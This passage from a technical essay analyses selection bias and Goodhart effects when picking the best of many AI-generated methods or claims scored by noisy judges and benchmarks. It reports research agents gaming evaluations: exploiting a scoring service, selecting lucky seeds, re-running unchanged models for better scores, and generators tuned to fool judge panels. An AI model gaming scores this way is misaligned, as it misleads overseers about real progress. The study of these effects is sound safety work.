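Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.31, and c was −0.69 s². After training, it still accepted about 96% of right answers, but 91% of wrong ones. The difference fell to 0.06 and c to −0.94 s², close to the point where choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. The acceptance rate for right answers could hardly rise further, so nearly all the added error was on wrong answers.

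A panel of judges did not prevent this. After the training, three models from different families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%, although two of the three had not been used in the training. When Zhou trained the generator to satisfy all three, the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in that training also accepted more of them, 85% instead of 56%. A generator trained to satisfy a whole panel can succeed by finding errors that the panel's members share, and other judges are likely to make the same errors.

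Researchers knew of this pattern before model judges became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised outputs against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. The normal model can't produce this reversal when s, e and c stay fixed, because a larger pool then only magnifies the existing gain. The reversal therefore means that the relation between score and value changed under optimisation.

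## Picking the best of many finished results

Once agents have run their experiments, the candidates are finished results, usually ranked by benchmark score. These scores also contain error, partly because they depend on which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and partly because two training runs of the same method with different random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) produce slightly different models. Researchers can measure the first source of error by scoring a model on new questions, and the second by training it again with a different seed.

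A lucky set of questions makes a model look better than it is, while a lucky seed produces a model that really is better. But the next person to use the method shouldn't expect an equally lucky seed, so for a team choosing a method, its true value is its average over both questions and seeds.

### Unlimited attempts at one test

Wen and colleagues, whose nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, used the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. A method's score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

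score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the best possible accuracy. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

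Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy were 80%, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change the score by 0.05.

The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, meaning data used to choose between models. The 0.97 is the top score from a long search on one set of questions, so it probably includes some luck. The human figure is also the best of several attempts, but of far fewer.

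Some agents selected directly for luck. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different seeds, kept the highest-scoring copy, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, the best of 20 seeds would average 0.056 above the method's mean score.

Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and carried on. A moderate limit would do little anyway, because the expected maximum depends so weakly on the number of attempts. Agents also exploited the scoring service and the datasets in other ways that the researchers had not predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team disqualified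 the entries it detected.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) explicitly banned seed picking. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had re-run an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the re-runs became a reported result.

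Even if re-runs are banned, an agent that tries 150 slightly different methods of similar quality still gets 150 chances at a lucky score.

### Tests that played no part in the search

Luck does not explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, because much of the improvement carried over to new data. Wen and colleagues applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and programming, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline there. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on programming. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. Testing on more questions about chatbot replies would not have revealed this weakness, because the method worked on them.

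The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of eliciting the larger model's preferences was too crude. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The 0.97 winner was therefore apparently not tried at that scale, and a single trial of another method is weak evidence about how it would have done.

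Chen and colleagues planned separate tests from the start. For each alignment failure, five agents tested methods on a small model and shared a leaderboard. They could see their scores on three to five public benchmarks but not the test questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The leaderboard used the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven results. For example, a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

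The researchers held out another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on it. Selection had not inflated these results, because nobody had used the benchmark to find the methods.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further testing, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer free of selection bias. Choosing among three equally good methods would inflate the chosen one's score by about 0.85 standard errors, much less than a search through 150 methods could.

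The final test used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test, while another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods made models safer than their untrained versions for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvement also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Nobody had selected methods by their Petri scores, but Claude models served as auditor, judge and researcher, so the audit may miss some of the same problems the researchers missed.

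For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. Lower Petri scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner was no safer than the median method, although each figure is uncertain by about 0.6. The leaderboard clearly separated bad methods from decent ones, but this test doesn't show that its rankings could identify the best of the decent ones. The top methods may have differed mostly in luck or benchmark-specific tricks, or the audit may have been too coarse to detect real differences.

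Tricks specific to one benchmark can be a much larger problem than noise. In a separate experiment on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the agents optimised a single benchmark. Their winner closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and on a third it did worse than the untrained model. Each of three larger teams working on jailbreaks also improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Re-running such a winner on its own benchmark would only reproduce the misleading score.

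Selection also favors methods with harmful side effects when the checks for them are weak. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. All ten reported methods still lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so each method passed individually, although drops in all ten are unlikely to be chance.

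In another experiment, the goal was to improve the Petri audit score itself. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Like the leaderboard scores, the 65% was the best of many results, and Petri could no longer test it independently because the experiment had optimized for Petri's score.

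### Comparing the best of 150 with 30 human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety and up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods for deception closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average.

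That comparison is between a maximum and an average. In the run shown in the paper, the agents tried 163 methods for deception. Even if agents and people had proposed methods of the same average quality and spread, and the benchmark scores had no errors, the best of 163 methods would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of six about 1.3. Part of the agents' advantage therefore comes from trying more methods, which is a real gain but doesn't require better ideas.

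The researchers also submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents received a score after every attempt. This feedback is especially valuable under the scoring rule, because a method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark or fails the ability check. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, though some might have needed only a small correction. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

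They also say that the agents' figure is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They don't estimate the bias, but the size of the benchmarks gives some idea of it. Each had about 200 questions, so a success rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. For a model that starts at 50%, 3.5 points is 7% of the gap to a perfect score.

Because the total is a geometric mean, luck on the weakest benchmark can change it a lot. The sycophancy winner closed 68% and 33% of the gap on two of its three benchmarks, and its total of 26% implies about 8% on the third. If luck raised that 8% to 15%, the total would rise to 32%. Errors of this size could account for much of the agents' lead on sycophancy, where Chen and colleagues report 26% for the agents and 12% for the best human idea, but they can't explain the lead on jailbreaks, where the figures are 67% and 10%.

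### Many attempts, few distinct ideas

Agents can also make many attempts without searching widely. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods. When all nine agents began with the same open instructions, they soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When each agent began with a different, loosely stated direction, their ideas stayed more varied, they progressed faster, and their final score was higher. Even the agents without assigned directions scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic.

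The same clustering is one reason agents did worse with the large pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance. Clustering leaves fewer distinct candidates and narrows the spread of their true values, and both effects lower the gain from selection.

However, starting in different directions doesn't always help. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave teams of five agents either five different human ideas, one shared idea or none. They measured the variety of recent methods by *entropy*, which is 0 bits when all the methods belong to one family and rises by one bit when the number of equally common families doubles. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, and teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits, or little more than one family. Teams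 without a human idea had the highest final score, but their lead was within the uncertainty.

Wen and colleagues' agents may have benefited from different directions because their problem was more open, or because the agents stayed spread out for longer. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't settle the question.

A rising best score is also poor evidence that agents are learning from their results. Across Chen and colleagues' ten failures, the best score so far reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the attempts. Random draws from a fixed bell curve with an average of zero would do nearly the same, because the expected maximum of 38 draws is about 80% of the expected maximum of 150. To detect learning, one would have to check whether the typical new method also improves.

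### Keeping every change that scores better

When agents build on their best results, a lucky winner also affects which candidates come next. Hu and Tang studied this in a simple loop. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting questions into 50 types. In each generation, the model sees the current instruction and four mistakes made using it, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small set of test items and adopts the best one only if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang ran most loops for 20 generations and measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

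The new versions all compete with the same instruction, so any error in its score affects all their measured gains equally. In Hu and Tang's model,

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

Let the true gains of K new versions have mean m and standard deviation s, and let e_own be the standard deviation of each version's own error. The shared error doesn't affect which new version has the highest score. Before the loop decides whether to accept that version, its measured gain overstates its true gain by

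k(K) · e_own² / √(s² + e_own²) + average shared error.

The average shared error is zero if the loop draws a fresh set of items each time. In the experiments, roughly half of the error variance was shared.

Only items on which two instructions give different results affect the comparison. If the instructions are about equally good and differ on 10% of items, the measured gain has a standard error of √(0.1/n), where n is the number of items. That is 7.9 percentage points for 16 items and 2.0 for 256.

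Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. Suppose a single new version is 8 points worse than the current instruction, and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points. It will appear better 16% of the time, and in those cases the loop will record an average gain of about 4 points even though the change lowers the true score by 8.

Harmful changes were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. The first rewrite of a bare instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

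If every rewrite is harmful, the loop can make the instruction steadily worse even though each accepted change appears to be an improvement. Suppose all four new versions in each generation are 2 points worse than the current instruction, errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, and half of the error variance is shared. With fresh test items each time, the loop accepts a new version in 71% of generations and loses an average of 1.4 points per generation. Using 16 times as many items reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 2 points and lowers the acceptance rate to 37%.

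### How far the loops overstated their progress

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance, then tested full loops with eight runs for each combination of model, task and number of test items. In the table, the real gain is the improvement on held-out items, in percentage points. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the loop's own items minus its accuracy on held-out items.

| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
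|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, question types | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, question types | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, bank customers' messages | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, school mathematics | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, inflation was between 13 and 20 points in every setting, but the harm from noisy selection varied. On question types, the loops with 16 items produced instructions 6 to 10 points worse than those with 256. On bank messages, they did almost as well as the loops with 256, because hardly any rewrite helped. The 16-item loops raised their own scores by 12.5 points on that task, while real accuracy changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier, smaller set of runs, real accuracy seemed to fall by about 5 points, but this did not recur. The steady downward drift therefore follows from the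 model but has not clearly appeared in full runs.

The overstatement persisted with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, the loops' average reported gain was 14.8 points on question types, while real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On bank messages, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the real gain was 0.2. Neither real change is distinguishable from zero.

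Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, which keeps a pool of candidates. When GEPA started from its own best earlier result and used 16 items, its reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Using 256 items did not detectably improve its final choice. GEPA had a fixed budget of evaluations, so more items per candidate meant fewer candidates. In one comparison, its pool contained nine programs with 256 items and 91 with 16. More accurate scores and a wider search helped the final result about equally, but only the more accurate scores showed correctly how good that result was.

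### When later candidates face the same test

Most such loops reuse the same test items in every generation, so an instruction that scored too high by luck keeps its inflated score, and every later version has to beat that score. For example, if the current instruction's score is 13 points too high, a new version that is really 5 points better and is scored accurately will appear 8 points worse.

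Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It raises the standard for later candidates without anyone setting a higher threshold. The effect is weaker when a rewrite shares more of the current instruction's luck. A rewrite that keeps most of the wording may get the same items right for the same reasons, and so have a lower standard to meet.

The evidence fits lock-in but doesn't separate it from other explanations. With 16 items, accepted changes to an instruction that had already won a comparison overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the model predicts 9.7 points for fresh items. In runs with 256 items, the share of new versions that beat the current instruction on the loop's own items fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that did better on held-out items fell only to 16%. But most of those held-out advantages were under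 1.8 points, too small to tell from chance, so the loops may have missed few real improvements.

Lock-in may even protect a loop from harmful changes. In one small trial with three runs of each kind, loops that drew new test items every generation accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while loops that reused their items accepted 16 changes and gained 21.3 points. The loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the trial suggests that new test items can remove the accumulated inflation from a loop's comparisons without improving the final result.

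### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most changes are harmful, a loop should apparently demand more than a slightly higher score. The normal model shows how much more. Treating errors as independent, with variance e², the expected true gain of a version with measured gain g is m + h² · (g − m). This is positive when

g > −m · e²/s².

Suppose the average rewrite loses 3 points, and the standard deviations are 4 points for true gains and 8 for measurement errors. The loop should accept a version only if its measured gain exceeds 12 points. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. When the average rewrite neither gains nor loses points (m = 0), accepting any measured gain is the best rule for a single decision.

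Hu and Tang tested a Bayesian rule of this kind, which also allowed for the shared error. They took m and s from earlier runs in which they had scored every candidate on many items. They also tested a rule that required a statistically significant improvement, and another that chose a winner on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

On single decisions with 16 fresh items, the Bayesian rule outperformed simple acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted fewer changes (8% compared with 44%). More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful, about the same share as under simple acceptance.

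Over whole runs with 16 reused items, none of the three rules beat simple acceptance:

- The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1. It did worst on mathematics, where its estimates of m and s came from a single earlier run.
- The split-half rule ended 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be chance.
- The significance test cost 7.4 and 12.3 points on question types. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs. All three were real improvements, but the loops missed many others.

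The best rule for a single decision may not be the best for a sequence of decisions. The Bayesian threshold doesn't account for how accepting a change affects later candidates, and lock-in may already make a loop strict enough about accepting changes. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also used short instructions and fairly small models, so stricter rules might do better where an accepted mistake is harder to reverse.

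Correcting the loops' reported gains was easier than improving their choices. In runs with 16 items, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It required a tenth as much evaluation as the loop's candidates did. An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points, so even an unbiased test can leave it unclear whether a particular loop has improved anything.

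## Whether the top-rated proposal is still the best choice

A team that only has to pick a proposal may not need an accurate estimate of its quality. It could accept that the winner's score of 82 is inflated and should be about 66, and run the winner anyway. This reasoning is correct in the normal model. It can fail if the judge is noisier about some proposals than others or occasionally makes enormous errors, and the team can't use it to decide whether any of the proposals is worth running.

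### When the highest score is the best bet

In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines a government programme that runs one noisy trial on each of 2,000 health treatments. The true values and the trials' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so a treatment's expected value is half its measured result. A treatment that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2, but that is still higher than the 1.5 expected from one that scores 3, so the treatment with the best result is still the best choice. One reply to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly argues that correcting the estimates usually leaves a decision unchanged, but that people should budget for less than the original estimate.

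The top-rated proposal has the highest expected value, but it is often not the best of the 1,000. If it is worth about 66, then about 11 of the others are typically worth more. The scores can't be used to identify them, and switching to any other proposal would lower the expected value.

This doesn't require true values to follow a bell curve. Suppose only that the errors are normal, with standard deviation e, and independent of the true values. Take two possible true values, a and a higher one b. The probability of a score v if the true value is b, divided by its probability if the true value is a, is

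exp[(b − a)(2v − a − b) / (2e²)].

This ratio grows with v, so a higher score always makes the higher true value more likely relative to the lower one, and the expected true value rises with the score. The winning score tends to rise as the pool grows, so adding candidates from the same source also raises the winner's expected true value.

### When the judge is noisier about some proposals

Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One proposal scores 1.5, and the judge's error on it has a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 3, but with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected values are

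1.5 · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2 and 3 · 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6.

The proposal with half the score is worth twice as much. The noisier one would need a score of 6 to match it.

In a large pool, the noisiest candidates tend to take all the top places. Neyman's second example has 1,000 trials with a noise of 1 and another 1,000 with a noise of 3. On average, the best result is about 4.6 in the first group and 10.2 in the second, but the expected values of the treatments behind those results are 2.3 and 1.0. Someone who picks the highest result overall will almost always pick from the noisy group, so doubling the pool by adding that group more than halves the winner's expected value. Even if the noisy treatments were better by a full standard deviation on average, the best-looking treatment from the precise trials would usually still be the better choice.

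The choice is harder if nobody knows which trials were noisy, because a very high result is then evidence of a noisy trial as well as of a good treatment. In Neyman's example, the treatment's expected value is 0.64 for a result of 2.5, 0.52 for a result of 4.5, and about 1.0 for a result of 10. In Neyman's more realistic case, most trials have noise between 1 and 3, but the noise has no upper limit. The expected value then peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and declines beyond that, so choosing the highest of many results would be a mistake.

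Novel proposals may be the hardest for judges to assess. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, suggests that more complicated or more highly optimised alignment plans are harder to evaluate, with exceptions such as a formal proof that a computer can check. It offers no measurements. The essay also expects such plans to differ more in how much they achieve, which would make their scores more reliable. In the example above, the proposal with a score of 3 is worth 0.6 if true values have a standard deviation of 1. If proposals of its kind have a standard deviation of 2, it is worth 1.5 and becomes the better choice. The two proposals are equally good when that standard deviation is about 1.6. Evidence that judges disagree more about novel proposals would therefore not be enough to justify marking them down.

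### When a few errors are very large

Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 99 proposals in 100 and 10 on the remaining one, and the team can't tell which proposals have the larger standard deviation. True values average 0 across the pool, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the approximate expected true value of the top-rated proposal.

| Candidates N | Ordinary errors only | One proposal in 100 badly misjudged |
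|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.25 |

A pool of 10 proposals usually contains none that are badly misjudged, but a pool of 1,000 contains about ten. One of those ten nearly always gets the top score, which is around 15 and almost all error. The team would do much better to choose from 100 proposals than from 1,000.

The winner's expected value can even fall all the way back to the pool average as N grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when this happens. Write X for the scoring error, so that V = μ + X, with X independent of μ. Their theorem has three conditions:

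- The true values have a finite mean.
- The errors are *subexponential*: for large t, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed t as a single error is. In other words, an extreme total nearly always comes from one extreme error, not from two moderate ones. Power-law and log-normal distributions have this property.
- Extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. For some p > 1, t^p · P(μ > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

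Under these conditions, E[μ | V ≥ t] approaches E[μ] as the threshold t rises. The same holds for picking the top-scoring proposal, because the score the winner has to beat rises without limit as the pool grows.

The proof depends on what produces an extreme score. With normal distributions, a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is much rarer. With subexponential errors, the most likely explanation is one extreme error, which can happen to any proposal, so the winner is like a proposal picked at random. The third condition needs p > 1 because a rare success can be valuable enough to affect the average. A one-in-t chance of a true value of t still adds 1 to it. If the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t², for example, the chance of a true value above t must fall faster than 1/t³.

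With light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the selected candidates' expected value grows without limit as the selection threshold rises, provided that true values have no upper limit. Their proof requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approach zero as t grows, where X is the error, and normal errors meet this condition. Heavy tails in the true values also help. According to a reply to *How much do you believe your results?*, if the best treatment is 10 standard deviations above average, normal errors hardly affect the estimate of its quality. When true values and errors have equally heavy tails, an extreme score is equally likely to be almost entirely merit or almost entirely error.

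To see which case applies to real judges, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on random strings of tokens, and one of them also on 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot. The scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did one model's scores on the random strings. The other model's results on the random strings were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring inputs also found no extreme scores. An error rate like the one in the table would have been visible in samples of this size, so the results are somewhat reassuring about these two models. But chatbot replies are much easier to assess than research plans, and the test looked at the models' scores without separating out the errors in them.

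The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a judge that scores from 0 to 100, because the scale limits how large its errors can be. The pattern in the table could still appear, because it requires only that the judge occasionally give an ordinary proposal a top score and score most proposals far lower.

### When the size of the error depends on merit

These theorems assume that errors are independent of true value. Without that assumption, normal errors can also mislead. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that makes no errors on proposals worth more than 1 or less than −1, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on everything in between. True values are normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge is unbiased for every proposal, yet proposals that score 2 are worth 0.87 on average, and those that score 6 are worth only 0.38. Proposals worth 6 are so rare that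 one scoring 6 is almost certainly an ordinary proposal with a huge error.

If the judge had a noise of 2 on every proposal, a proposal that scored 6 would have an expected value of 1.2, and the expected value would rise without limit as the score rose. Removing the errors on the best proposals therefore makes a top score less informative. Without those errors, the expected value approaches 1, the top of the range in which the judge makes errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their main point holds because the expected value still stops growing.

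The winner can also be worse than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to Kwa and Thomas's essay, shows that this is impossible if errors are independent of true value, because for any given size of error, requiring a high score only rules out the lower true values. If errors depend on true value, it can happen even with an unbiased judge. For example, suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful and worth −10, and the judge's error on it is either +30 or −30 with equal probability. It then scores 20 or −40. If no other proposal scores above 5, a harmful one wins about 99% of the time in a pool of 1,000. The covariance between value and error is zero here, so the covariance formula for shared errors would not reveal the problem.

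Dependence seems more likely than heavy tails to be a problem in judging alignment research. A reply to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that an expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but that the usual relation between rating and quality would not hold for a proposal that manipulates its reader with superhuman skill. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that quality eventually declined when they optimised outputs against a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence as the explanation.

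### Whether the winner is worth running

The best proposal in a pool can still be a poor use of resources. Suppose another project would use the same staff and computing time and achieve the equivalent of 60 points. The team should run a proposal that scored 82 if the judge's reliability is 0.5, which makes the proposal worth about 66, but not if the reliability is 0.1, which makes it worth about 53. A team that took the score at face value would run the proposal in both cases. The alternative might even be to ignore the pool and let agents develop ideas as they work, since Wen and colleagues' agents made more progress that way than when they worked from ideas written in advance.

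Differences in cost can also change which proposal in the pool is the best choice, even if the judge is equally noisy about all of them. Suppose the pool has an average of 0 and the scores have a reliability of 0.5. One proposal scores 3 and costs 1.0 to run, in the same units, and another scores 2 and costs 0.3. The first looks better on score minus cost, at 2.0 compared with 1.7. But their expected values are 1.5 and 1.0, so after costs the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.7. Selection inflates the estimated benefits but not the costs, so a team that trusts raw scores will tend to choose proposals that are too expensive.

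### Drafting thirty claims and keeping ten

Whether selection finds better research ideas is difficult to test, because nobody knows whether most ideas are true. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by using claims that can be checked against two complete tables of machine learning results. NAS-Bench-201 covers all 15,625 designs in a family of small neural networks, tested on three sets of images. HPOBench covers 30,000 ways of configuring a simpler network. A typical claim is that a particular change to a design helps less when a certain connection is missing. For NAS-Bench-201, a claim counts as true if the difference is in the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points on all three sets of images. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true.

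Yang and Shi wanted claims that were surprising as well as true, so they used two measures. *Precision* is the share of a run's claims that are true. *Excess truth* compares the claims with the expectations of a panel of other language models, which rated every possible claim without seeing the data. Yang and Shi adjusted these ratings to fit how often claims of each kind hold. If T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted probability, then

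excess truth = sum of (T − π) over the run's claims.

A true claim that the panel considered 30% likely adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3.

In the successful procedure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts 30 claims. A separate call to the same model then selects ten, keeping claims that it considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to rate below 50%. The table gives averages over 24 runs of each procedure on NAS-Bench-201.

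| How Sonnet's ten claims were chosen | Precision | Excess truth per run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrote only ten | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Random ten from the pools of 30 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| Ten that it believed but expected others to doubt, same pools | 0.83 | 2.87 |
| Ten that it considered most likely, similar pools | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Both selection rules gave higher precision than a random choice, so even an imperfect judge improved the selection. Only the rule about doubt raised excess truth, by 1.77 claims per run compared with asking for ten claims directly. The panel usually also rates the claims that Sonnet rates most likely as likely, so those claims get little credit.

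Drafting more claims also helped GPT-6 Astra if the claims differed. When it wrote 40 claims in one call and kept the ten most likely, its precision rose from 0.69 to 0.82 on NAS-Bench-201 and from 0.90 to 0.97 on HPOBench. Four separate runs of ten claims produced only 21 distinct claims on NAS-Bench-201 and 14 on HPOBench, and selecting from those raised precision by just 0.01 and 0.06, respectively. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small tests and read their results before making its claims. It did better with the real results than with shuffled results or none, but on HPOBench the single call for 40 claims did equally well with fewer tokens.

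Yang and Shi limit their main result to one generator and one table. They picked the procedure from 19 evaluations after seeing the results, which can itself favor a lucky winner, but in fresh runs the gain shrank only from 1.98 to 1.77. A greater weakness is that a few claims recur in many runs. Ten claims account for nearly all of the gain over asking directly. One of the ten is a false claim that Sonnet often made when asked directly and that missed the 2-point threshold by only 0.07 points. Allowing for chance in which claims recur widens the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. If Sonnet's own ratings replace the panel's, the gain is no longer clearly above zero.

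It is also unclear how the rule works. When Yang and Shi asked Sonnet separately for its probabilities, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. On GPT-6 Astra's claims, the rule beat choosing the most likely claims on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench. The panel's surprise is also not the same as an expert's surprise.

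### Tuning the generator for a judge's rating

In a second experiment, Yang and Shi used an automatic search to rewrite the generator's instructions and raise a model judge's ratings. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave each set of claims one rating from 1 to 10 for novelty and another for quality. They ran the search with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, then gave the resulting instructions to other generators and applied them to HPOBench.

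| Generator and table | Rating before | Rating after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, NAS-Bench-201 | not rated | not rated | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Opus 5.5, NAS-Bench-201 | 8.25 | 8.88 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, NAS-Bench-201 | 8.04 | 8.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5, HPOBench | 8.12 | 9.17 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Opus 5.5, HPOBench | 8.17 | 9.96 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
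| GPT-6 Astra, HPOBench | 8.33 | 8.63 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Ratings rose in every comparison that included them, while the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%. Part of the fall occurred because the tuned instructions banned the two kinds of claim that were most often true, on the grounds that experts would find them obvious. But on HPOBench, only 35% to 43% of claims made with the tuned instructions were true, compared with 80% to 96% of claims of the same kind made without them. These results come from one search and one set of instructions, so they don't establish how often tuning for a judge has this effect.

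The two results are compatible because the searches behind them had different targets. Both searches were automatic, and both produced instructions for the generator to draft a larger pool and keep ten. But the search that produced the successful rule rewarded true claims that other models doubted. Its measure of doubt later proved flawed, but the search never rewarded a false claim. The search for higher ratings did not check whether claims were true, so a false claim could get a high rating by seeming novel.

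The judge's ratings contained some information about truth. Before any tuning, its quality rating tended to be higher for sets with more true claims (a correlation of 0.53), while its novelty rating tended to be higher for sets that the panel considered less likely (a correlation of −0.58 with the panel's probability). The search raised the total mainly through novelty. When GPT-6 Astra rated the same claims, it gave the tuned sets more points for novelty and fewer for quality in all six comparisons. Its total stayed level or rose slightly, so a team that looked only at the total would have missed the drop in quality ratings.

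## Correcting the scores and retesting the winners

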